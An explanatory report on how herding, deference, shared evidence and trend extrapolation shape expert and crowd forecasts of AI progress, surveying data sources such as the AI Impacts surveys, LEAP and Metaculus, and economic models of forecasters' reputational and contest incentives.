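# Herding and Trend Extrapolation in Expert Forecasts of AI Progress

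## What herding and trend extrapolation mean

Herding and trend extrapolation are two habits that can make forecasts misleading. Forecasters herd when they publish a figure closer to everyone else's than their own best estimate is. They extrapolate a trend when they assume the recent rate of change will continue, for example that a quantity that doubled last year will double again next year. Economists have studied both habits for decades among stock analysts and professional forecasters of inflation and growth. Both habits are now a concern in AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

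Surveys of researchers, forecasting websites and small research groups all publish AI timelines, and the dates often sit close together or shift in the same direction within weeks. This makes it hard for anyone planning around them to know how much evidence they have, because ten similar forecasts might each draw on separate evidence or might all draw on the same evidence.

A clear case occurred in November 2026. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an inside look at how much AI is speeding up research at the company Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All six authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI so good that a company would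 rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. Previously, the most bullish of the six had given even odds of that happening before 2029. They named the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change. By November 18, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was covering a whole round of such revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which described them as a response to the same report. The next day, Defense One published the news story *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline attributed to "experts" the view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

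A lot of forecasters hold the new dates, but many of their revisions trace back to one document. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in it that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways even by those who saw it. This doesn't make the new dates wrong, but it does make the number of people who hold them a poor guide to how well supported they are.

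### A model of one forecaster

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), a survey of how incentives shape economic forecasts, contains a small piece of mathematics that makes the problem easier to handle.

Call the truth x. Here x is the year in which some AI milestone will actually arrive. Public information is what every forecaster and the audience already know, and it includes the consensus forecast, meaning the mean or median of the forecasts that others have already made. Public information yields an expectation, m, with precision v. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a firm expectation has high precision and a vague one has low precision.) Each forecaster also has private information, which is evidence or judgement that the others lack. The model boils this down to a single signal, s, equal to the truth plus some random error, with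 precision t. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the forecaster's best estimate is

honest forecast = (t s + v m) / (t + v)

This is a weighted average in which the private signal has weight t/(t + v). The honest forecast is what the forecaster believes after weighing both kinds of information.

Suppose the consensus for the milestone is 2036, but one forecaster's own work, taken alone, points to 2030. If she thinks her signal and the consensus are equally precise, each gets half the weight and her honest forecast is 2033. If her signal is only a fifth as precise, its weight is one-sixth and her honest forecast is 2035. If it is five times as precise, her honest forecast is 2031.

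The forecaster who settles on 2033 has already moved three years toward other people's view, and she was right to. Moving one's actual belief toward the views of others is called deference. Herding happens afterward, when she reports a forecast closer to the consensus than her own belief. If she believes 2033 and publishes 2035, she has herded by two years. If she publishes 2031 instead, her forecast is further from the consensus than her belief, which economists call exaggeration or anti-herding.

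A forecaster can give private information too little or too much weight because the honest weight is between zero and one. Career concerns (a forecaster's interest in how a forecast will affect their reputation for ability, and so their future rewards) can pull a report toward the consensus, while a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster gets attention pulls it away.

An outsider sees only the published date and the consensus, and so can't tell whether a forecaster is herding. A published date of 2035 is herding if the forecaster's signal was as good as the public expectation, but honest if the signal was a fifth as good.

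### Why forecasts cluster

Clustering means that published forecasts lie close together. Herding can cause it, but so can shared evidence, reasonable deference and chance, and the resulting clusters look much the same from outside.

Shared evidence is probably the most common cause of similar forecasts. Forecasters who read the same test results will reach similar dates without looking at one another's forecasts. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) calls this "spurious" herding and gives the example of investors who all hold fewer shares after interest rates jump. A summary of research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticizes empirical work on markets for treating clusters of trades as herds.

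In the model, forecasters can agree more when they know less, even if none of them herd. Suppose the public expectation has a standard deviation of six years, and each forecaster's private signal scatters around the truth with a standard deviation of six years. Honest forecasters then give their signals half weight, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of three years. If the standard deviation of the signals is eighteen years instead, each signal deserves a weight of only one-tenth, and the standard deviation of the honest forecasts falls to 1.8 years. Marinovic and colleagues make the same point against researchers who had taken a narrow spread of forecasts, combined with large errors, as a strong sign of herding.

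Agreement among honest forecasters can therefore be surprisingly weak evidence, because they all use the same public expectation and share its error. If the public expectation and each private signal are equally precise, the errors of any two honest forecasts have a correlation of one-half, and a plain average of twenty forecasts is about as accurate as 1.9 independent forecasts of the same quality. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling on their combined precision tends to be "remarkably low". Someone who knew t, v and m could undo the weighting and recover the private signals, but readers of AI forecasts do not know t or v.

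Reasonable deference can have a similar effect. It is sensible to give weight to people who know more, but a chain of such deferrals can carry very little information. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when the underlying knowledge came from perhaps ten people, though Clarke had not measured this. A reader, Evan Gaensbauer, replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would very soon pass a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted believed it, and when he asked further up the chain, he found that the source of all their opinions was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The prediction was roughly right, since AI passed the threshold about a year later.

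Bikhchandani and Sharma show how following others can go wrong even when everyone reasons sensibly. Investors decide one after another whether to buy. Each has a private signal, good or bad, and sees what earlier investors did but not why. Suppose the first two buy. The third has a bad signal, but reasons that the first buyer must have had a good one, which cancels hers, and that the second more likely than not had a good one too. So she buys. She would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth investor learns nothing from her purchase and is in the same position she was. Everyone after that buys too. Economists call this an information cascade. If each signal is right 55% of the time, even a crowd of hundreds settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, only slightly less often than the 45% for a lone investor who trusts her own signal. A forecast in years reveals more of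 what its author thinks than a yes-or-no purchase does, so cascades among forecasters should be less complete.

Bikhchandani and Sharma count the cascade as herding because investors change their decisions after watching others. For forecasts, a narrower definition that excludes cascades is more helpful. The third investor believes in her purchase, but a forecaster who believes 2033 and publishes 2035 withholds her own estimate from readers. Someone who defers to others can also say so and name the people they follow, as Clarke asked.

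The remaining explanation for forecasts moving together is chance. If four forecasters revise for unrelated reasons, and each is as likely to move later as earlier, all four will move the same way one time in eight. Someone who follows eight milestones should expect about one unanimous shift, and people will talk about that one rather than the others.

Chance is a weak explanation for the November 2026 revisions, since so many of the forecasters who revised gave the same reason. Shared evidence certainly played a part, because the forecasters named it. Outsiders almost certainly deferred to METR as well, because they could not see the redacted material and had to trust METR's reading of it. It is unknown whether anyone also herded by publishing a date they did not quite believe. Statistical tests for herding exist, but *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) showed that the usual ones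 can indicate herding among forecasters who pay no attention to each other.

### When extending a trend is the right forecast

Whether "they just extrapolated" is a valid criticism of forecasters depends on how long unusual rates of change tend to last.

Clements models this with a simple equation, in which a quantity in one period equals some fraction φ of its value in the period before, plus a random shock. Suppose the quantity is how far the pace of AI progress stands above its long-run average, and that the average pace is 1 and last year's was 2. If φ is 1, the excess lasts, and the best forecast for next year is a pace of 2. If φ is one-half, the best forecast is 1.5 for next year and 1.25 for the year after. If φ is zero, last year was a fluke and the best forecast is 1. Of these three cases, extrapolating last year's pace gives the best forecast only when φ is 1. Bikhchandani and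 Sharma make a similar point about investors who buy whatever has lately gone up. The strategy makes no sense if prices already reflect all the news, but may be rational if investors take time to absorb news.

AI progress might also break the pattern in the other direction. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the pace will keep rising, and even forecasters who fully extend last year's pace will underestimate progress.

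The recent pace is also uncertain. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster who sees this estimate has to decide how far to move an existing forecast. The formula for the honest forecast applies here too, with m as the old forecast and s as what the new evidence suggests. If the old forecast is 2036, the new evidence points to 2030, and both are equally precise, the warranted forecast revision (the change between an earlier and a later forecast of the same thing) is three years, to 2033. Moving to 2031 would be overreaction, a bigger revision than the evidence warrants, and moving only to 2035 would be underreaction. The herding example used the same dates, but herding is a gap between what forecasters believe and what they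 report, whereas forecasters who overreact may sincerely believe what they report.

AI forecasters extrapolate trends openly, and their results depend on the slope and shape they assume. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines partly because it now thought this measure was doubling faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one, so the new rate brings a forecast that far out forward by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that people disagree strongly about whether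 each doubling will come faster than the last, and that the disagreement "can lead to vastly different predictions". In November, one of the three forecasters' simple extensions of recent progress put the superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and another put it in mid-2028.

Forecasts of AI progress have so far missed in both directions. Resolution is the settling of a forecast question against what happened, and forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a milestone forecast for 2033 arrives in 2031, the error is minus two years. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo put it nearer 75%. In *Recent AI progress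 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd judged that the figures he had given in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026 were too slow. In November, progress at Anthropic sped up to what Lifland and colleagues estimated was 1.7 times the historical pace from AI's contribution alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that less than a 4% chance.

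Reactions to the surprise could be criticized as both too strong and too late. Mowshowitz worried that some people were "taking this too far too fast", but also that many of the updates were overdue, because those making them should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their internal pace. The same forecaster could make both mistakes by ignoring a year of steady gains and then, within a week, moving a predicted date earlier by more than a single report could justify.

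## Choosing the AI forecasts to examine

Most published AI forecasts are medians, and a median can be the same whether or not forecasters herd. Suppose five forecasters privately expect a milestone in 2029, 2031, 2035, 2041 and 2051. If each moves halfway to the median before publishing, the dates become 2032, 2033, 2035, 2038 and 2043. The median is still 2035, but the range has shrunk from 22 years to 11. Testing for herding therefore requires the individual forecasts, which alone rules out much of what newspapers quote.

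### What a data set has to contain

The data must include both the individual answers and the consensus each forecaster could see on the day she answered. A researcher who has only the final consensus can mistake leaders for followers. Suppose a forecaster published 2032 in March, when the consensus was 2036, and the consensus then moved to 2033 by June. She will look like a follower because her forecast is only one year from the June consensus, though it was four years from the consensus when she published it.

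Most herding tests need resolved outcomes too, because these give an indirect view of the honest forecast. Suppose a forecaster answers many questions and usually publishes a date about a year earlier than the consensus, while the events usually happen three years earlier than the consensus. She had useful information and gave it too little weight, which is what herding would produce. A single early arrival could be luck, so the tests need dozens of resolved questions, preferably ones whose outcomes aren't strongly correlated. The outcomes of AI milestones mostly are correlated, so forty AI questions may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of unrelated ones.

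Tests for overreaction need at least two forecasts of the same thing by the same person, because the researcher compares each revision with the error that remains after it. A forecaster who revises her forecast for an event from 2036 to 2031 has moved too far if it happens in 2033. If she does this on many questions, she overreacts. A third forecast can partly substitute for the outcome, since people who overreact tend to reverse some of the revision later.

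Group averages are a poor substitute because the group's membership changes. If half of a panel says 2040 and half says 2060, the average is 2050. If half of the 2060 camp then stops answering, the average falls to about 2047, though nobody has changed their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, in which the number of experts who finished the questionnaire fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

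The question also has to keep the same wording throughout, and in AI forecasting this matters more than one might expect.

### The AI Impacts surveys and the effect of wording

AI Impacts, a small research organization, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asked people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones, and received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. A 2026 review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

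The organizers asked about human-level AI in two ways and randomly assigned respondents to one of them. Some gave a date for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave a date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years.

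An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Someone who answered both questions consistently would not give occupations the later date. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires in addition to capability. But the questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, so the organizers can't have meant to include deployment, though some respondents may have had it in mind. It seems more likely that respondents thought of different things when answering the two questions. Those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and which job would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a hard case may well give a later date than someone who considers "every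 task" in the abstract.

Smaller changes in a question also matter, such as whether it asks for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

These framing differences can be much larger than a plausible herding effect. In the earlier example, a forecaster who published 2035 against a consensus of 2036 had herded by two years. Suppose a researcher takes the consensus from another survey, whose framing makes answers twelve years later, and so records it as 2048. The forecaster's 2035 is now thirteen years from the recorded consensus, so the researcher will count her as unusually bold even though she herded. The framing error is six times the size of the herding effect. If the researcher mixed the tasks and occupations questions, the error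 could be more than thirty times the effect.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the median for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The definitions stayed the same, so wording doesn't explain the change. But the organizers drew the 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the rounds. The medians alone can't show how much of the shift came from new respondents and how much from people who changed their minds.

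Even a single survey round has a selection problem, because researchers who reply differ from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that both traits were associated with earlier predicted dates for human-level AI.

The AI Impacts surveys are of limited use for studying herding because respondents answered privately and could not see one another's forecast dates, although anyone in the 2023 sample could have read the published results from 2016 and 2022. The surveys are more useful for studying revisions, because two research teams matched some later respondents to the answers they had given in 2016. Those matched responses are the data to request from the series. Some of the narrower milestones have also been reached, so a researcher can calculate forecast errors for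 those.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to what a herding test needs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mainly on geopolitics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and could revise their answers. Later they read the reasoning of other teams. The median expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

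The stages let a researcher compare people's answers before and after they saw anyone else's views, which ordinary surveys don't allow. This comparison doesn't separate herding from deference, but how much the answers changed sets a rough upper limit on herding within the team.

Outcomes are known for part of the tournament, and the institute published its first accuracy results in September 2025. The extinction questions will remain open for decades. The 80 experts included specialists in nuclear, biological and climate risks, so fewer than 80 were AI experts. The superforecasters had shown their skill on subjects quite unlike AI, and when Todd scored several groups on recent AI progress, they had underestimated it most.

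### The LEAP panel

The same institute launched LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues received responses from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, chosen because policymakers would be most inclined to consult them.

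On many questions each panelist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so the organizers can distinguish each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Across those questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and individuals' own uncertainty for the other 49%. For 2030, the middle half of the experts put the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI between 9% and 30%. This spread does not rule out herding, because the experts' honest forecasts could have differed even more.

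The panel is not a random sample of experts either. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the organizers' four lists, or 7%, completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The share of employees of leading AI labs fell from 18% to 8%. The organizers reweighted the answers, counting each lab employee about twice, and their main results barely changed.

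Reweighting works well if the lab employees who answered resemble those who didn't, but it can't recover what the missing employees know. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the data lack private information on the questions where there is most of it. The organizers also let invitees recommend other people, which led to 172 more invitations, many of them probably to people who share sources with whoever recommended them.

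LEAP panelists also share the background material that the organizers provide with each question. For the question on generative AI at work, the organizers gave a baseline of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% by 2030, which is nine times the baseline panelists were shown but only a little over four times the revised one. Panelists who multiplied the baseline to get their forecasts would all have come out too low, so their answers would cluster even without herding.

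#### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The eighth round (Wave 8) ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and was the first to repeat a question from the original survey. Panelists gave probabilities for the level AI will be at in 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, about two-thirds of the 399 in the original count.

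The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages changed little, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. The experts also became more alike, as the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Herding may explain some of this, because panelists can see the group's results once the institute publishes them. But both groups had also just watched the same nine months of AI progress, and superforecasters who started lower had more room to revise upward. The matched averages fit both explanations. A researcher with the individual answers could at least check whether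 the people furthest from the published median moved toward it more than the rest, and by more than random variation would produce.

Testing for overreaction requires another round of the panel, because each person has revised their forecast only once and the outcome is due in 2040. The organizers intend to repeat such questions once a year, so a third answer should arrive in 2027.

#### The date for AGI

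Wave 8 of LEAP also included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The words "if that happens" matter. The experts' other median answers were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it happens. A single forecaster who held all of these views, including a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, would reach even odds overall only when her conditional probability reached 62.5%, in about 2057. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional date from elsewhere would therefore introduce an error of about seven years, which is again larger than the herding in the example.

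The definition of AGI is also uncertain. In the main text of the Forecasting Research Institute post, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote describes it as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. AI could easily meet these two standards years apart. A researcher should get the exact questionnaire before using the 2050 date.

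Another question in the same round shows why the date of each answer matters. The organizers asked for the longest time horizon, METR's measure, that any AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The longest was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists who answered in April therefore had different evidence available from those who answered on May 10. If a researcher pools their forecasts, the early group will seem more cautious than the late group, though the two may differ only in what news they had seen.

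#### Questions that are easy to misread

Even a carefully worded question can be misinterpreted by the people who wrote it. In the first round, the organizers asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average expert answered 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected the description. A panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would answer 23%, and so would one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would, so the data can't be used to distinguish between these very different views of 2030.

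Small details of wording can also decide how a forecast resolves. In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone scoring those forecasts has to apply the question's narrow wording, even if the event resembles what the forecasters had in mind.

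Wave 9 did contain one design worth copying. The organizers asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, once assuming slow progress and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. With a single question, two forecasters who agreed about the dangers but disagreed about the pace would seem to disagree about the dangers. Asking separately better shows where their private judgements differ.

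### Metaculus and AI Digest

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can register, forecast and revise as often as they like. It could in principle supply everything on the list: individual forecasts with dates, repeated revisions, fixed resolution rules, settled questions and a consensus that forecasters see as they work. But the public mainly sees the combined forecast, called the community prediction. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved from about fifty years away to about five as of 2025, even on questions that require robotics.

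The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts. It takes each user's latest forecast, ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights the one at position n in proportion to e raised to the square root of n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about seven times as much as the one at position 64 (e to the power 10 against e to the power 8), and the newest twelve carry about half of the total weight.

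Recency weighting reduces the influence of old, abandoned forecasts on the community prediction, which is useful to a reader who wants a current estimate. It also makes the prediction poor evidence of how individuals react. Suppose a dramatic result comes out, and 12 excited users out of 100 update the same evening while the other 88 do nothing. The community prediction can jump by years, as if the whole community had overreacted, when most members had not reacted. If the 88 then log in and repeat their old forecasts, the prediction will drift back, as if the community had corrected an overreaction.

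Researchers therefore need each forecaster's history and need to know who the forecasters are. Metaculus users decide for themselves whether to take part, which questions to answer, and when to return. Some users are AI agents, which held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament as of August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Agents built on the same few language models may make the same mistakes without seeing one another's forecasts, so it is worth checking whether a data set includes agents and, if it does, analyzing them separately.

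AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, runs a yearly survey with a shorter horizon. Around the turn of the year, visitors forecast measures such as benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue twelve months ahead. Because the questions resolve within a year, the survey is one of the quickest ways to collect forecast errors on AI. But the respondents are volunteers who follow AI closely, most of them answer each question only once, and the questions change as old benchmarks become too easy. The survey can show whether the crowd's forecasts were too high or too low in a given year, but not much about how a person responds to new evidence.

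Published timelines by named forecasters, such as those of the AI Futures Project, fill that last gap for a handful of people who explain every change. For anything larger, the choice depends on the test:

| Source | Herding toward a visible consensus | Overreaction or underreaction | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Weak: respondents answered privately | Only for people matched across rounds | Some narrow milestones |
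| 2022 tournament | Best: answers before and after discussion | Possible between stages, on settled questions | Short-range questions |
| LEAP | Possible, with individual answers and their dates | One revision so far; a third answer due in 2027 | Questions already due |
| Metaculus | Strong, but only with individual histories | Strong, but only with individual histories | Many settled questions |
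| AI Digest surveys | Very weak: usually one answer each | No | Yes, within a year |

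## Working out what each forecaster is rewarded for

Two forecasters who both expect an AI milestone in 2033 may publish different dates because one fears embarrassment and the other wants to win a prize. Before testing forecasts for herding, a researcher therefore needs some idea of what each forecaster gains from being right, seeming well informed or getting noticed.

Economists have worked out these incentives most fully for managers and financial analysts, who earn more when people think they are well informed. The economists' models differ mainly in how the audience judges a forecaster, which determines whether she herds or exaggerates. In the running example, the consensus is 2036 and one forecaster's private signal is 2030. The two are equally precise, so her honest forecast is 2033.

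### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers copy one another's investments while ignoring what they know themselves. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, but neither knows their own type. Smart managers get a useful signal about whether the investment will pay off, and dumb ones get noise. Employers see both decisions, learn how the investment turned out, and judge who is smart. The managers care only about that judgement.

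Suppose half of all managers are smart, an investment is as likely to pay as not, and a dumb manager's signal is a coin flip. A smart manager's signal is right 75% of the time, and two smart managers always see the same signal because they study the same evidence. The first manager declines to invest, which reveals a bad signal. The second has a good signal. The two cancel, so she thinks the chances are even. These are the odds that employers would then give of her being smart, if they took her decision to reveal her signal:

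| Her decision | If the investment pays | If it fails | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, against the first manager | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Decline, like the first manager | 50% | 64% | 57% |

If the second manager is wrong alone, her reputation falls sharply. If both managers are wrong, it stays at 50%, because two smart managers might both have trusted the same misleading evidence. Being right alone doesn't raise it above 50%, because two smart managers never disagree, so if these two disagree, at least one of them is dumb.

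Once employers notice that second managers always copy, they will learn nothing from a copy and will leave their estimate of the second manager at 50%. That is still better for her than 33%, so she copies whatever her signal is, and nobody benefits from her information.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this result depended on smart managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. If smart managers' errors are independent and the investment starts at even odds, the second manager does equally well (47%) by copying or contradicting the first. But if the investment starts with a 40% chance of paying off, she gets 49% by copying the first manager's refusal and 44% by contradicting it. Even odds are a special case, so copying requires little more than public information that favors one choice.

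### Seeming to have seen the truth

Investing is a yes-or-no choice, but a forecaster can shift the date in an AI timeline by any amount. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models this kind of forecast. Its forecaster has no predecessor to copy. She publishes a date, and once the outcome is known, the audience judges how good her private information was. She doesn't know how good it is either, but she wants the audience to think it is good.

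The audience already knows the consensus, so it judges her only on what she adds to it. If it believes that she reports honestly, it can infer her signal of 2030 from her forecast of 2033, because an honest forecast lies halfway between the signal and the consensus when the two are equally precise. Once the outcome is known, it checks how close 2030 was to the truth.

She would rather it recovered a signal of 2033. That is her best estimate of the truth, so she expects her actual signal to turn out three years too early, and a forecaster who had seen 2033 would look better on average. To pass for that forecaster, she must publish what that person would honestly publish, which is halfway between 2033 and 2036, or 2034.5. In general, the weight on her signal falls from t/(t + v) to the square of that fraction, here from one-half to one-quarter.

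The forecaster has herded by moving her prediction a year and a half toward the consensus. She did this to make her private information look better than it is, not to fit in.

The result depends heavily on how the audience judges her. If it counted the years between the published date and the truth, she would do best by publishing her honest forecast, 2033. She would also be honest if the audience mistook her published date for her raw signal, if there were no public information, or if her signal were perfect. She shades her forecast only if the audience subtracts what was already public from her published date and believes that date is her honest forecast.

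#### Why the shading can't last

Once the audience learns about the shading, it will again read 2034.5 as a signal of 2030. To pass for someone who saw 2033, she must now publish 2035.25. When the audience adjusts to that, she must publish about 2035.6. The process continues toward 2036, where every forecaster repeats the consensus and the date conveys nothing. At each step along the way, she still wants the audience to misread her signal, so no system of exact dates stays believable.

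A vaguer message can still be credible. If her signal is earlier than 2036, she thinks the truth probably is too, so she has no reason to lie about the direction. She does have a reason to lie about how far her signal is from 2036. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, forecasters therefore credibly communicate only whether their signals are earlier or later than the consensus.

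A forecaster whose signal was 2030 and one whose signal was 2035 both report "earlier". If the public expectation and the signals each have a standard deviation of six years, as in the previous example, a reader should expect about 2032.6 after hearing "earlier" and about 2039.4 after hearing "later". Either report reduces the reader's expected squared error by about 64% as much as an honest date would.

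*The Economist* reported in 1995 that a group of London garbage collectors had forecast the economy surprisingly well. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the garbage collectors had no forecasting reputation to protect.

A vague remark about AI, such as "sooner than most people think", fits this model, but it also fits a speaker who just doesn't know. *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), a companion paper by the same two economists, shows that exact honesty breaks down under almost any continuous kind of private information. It also shows that adding rivals doesn't fix or reverse the problem as long as each forecaster's reward rises smoothly with her reputation, though a prize for the single best forecast does reverse it.

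### When only the winner counts

Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze a contest in which a very large number of forecasters submit dates at once, and whoever comes closest to the truth wins, sharing the prize with anyone who gave the same date. A forecaster's expected prize is then proportional to the chance that her date is right divided by the number of rivals who would have picked that date if it were right.

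We first assume that all her rivals are honest. Their forecasts will center on 2034.5 if the truth is 2033 and on 2033 if the truth is 2030, so fewer of them will be near the truth in the second case. Given her signal, 2030 is 22% less likely to be right than 2033, but if it is right she would share the prize with 31% fewer rivals, so submitting 2030 makes her expected prize about 13% larger. The best date she can submit is 2030, her raw signal.

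If all her rivals reason the same way and submit their raw signals, the signals scatter evenly around the truth, wherever it falls. No date is then less crowded than another, so her best entry is 2033 again. The equilibrium is somewhere in between, at a weight C that is each forecaster's best choice when everyone else uses it too.

To find C, call her published date f and her honest forecast h. If the truth is f, her rivals' dates center on Cf + (1 − C)m, and their variance is C²/t. Her expected prize is highest where

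(t + v)(f − h) = t (1 − C)²/C² × (f − m)

The left side is what she loses by moving a little further from her honest forecast, and the right side is what she gains from a thinner crowd. If she uses the same weight as everyone else, then f − m is C(s − m). The honest forecast gives h − m = t(s − m)/(t + v). Substituting both and simplifying leaves

v C² + t C − t = 0

At equal precision this becomes C² + C − 1 = 0, so C is 0.618. She publishes a forecast of about 2032.3, eight months earlier than the date she actually believes.

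This exaggeration can last even when everybody knows about it, because the prize depends directly on the published date, not on what the audience infers from it. A reader who knew t and v could undo the exaggeration and recover every signal. Contest forecasts are therefore distorted but potentially more informative than the vague reports of forecasters who care only about reputation.

The contest also changes what a wide spread of forecasts means. When the standard deviation of forecasters' signals rises from six years to eighteen, the spread of honest forecasts falls from 3 years to 1.8, while the spread of contest forecasts rises from 3.7 years to 5.1. If nobody has any private information, contest forecasts are spread as widely as the public expectation itself. A wide range of AI dates could therefore come from people who know a lot, or from people who know almost nothing and want to be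 the one who got the date right.

### Both motives at once

Most forecasters care about their reputation and would also like to win. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives with a number θ, which measures how strongly forecasters care about reputation relative to the prize. The contest equation gains one term:

v C² + t C − t + 2θv/(t + v) = 0

The table gives the solutions for the running example, with θ as a fraction of v.

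| Reputation motive θ | Weight on her signal | Published date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prize only) | 0.62 | 2032.3 |
| v/4 | 0.50 | 2033.0 |
| v/2 | 0.37 | 2033.8 |
| 3v/4 | 0.21 | 2034.8 |
| just under v | near 0 | near 2036 |

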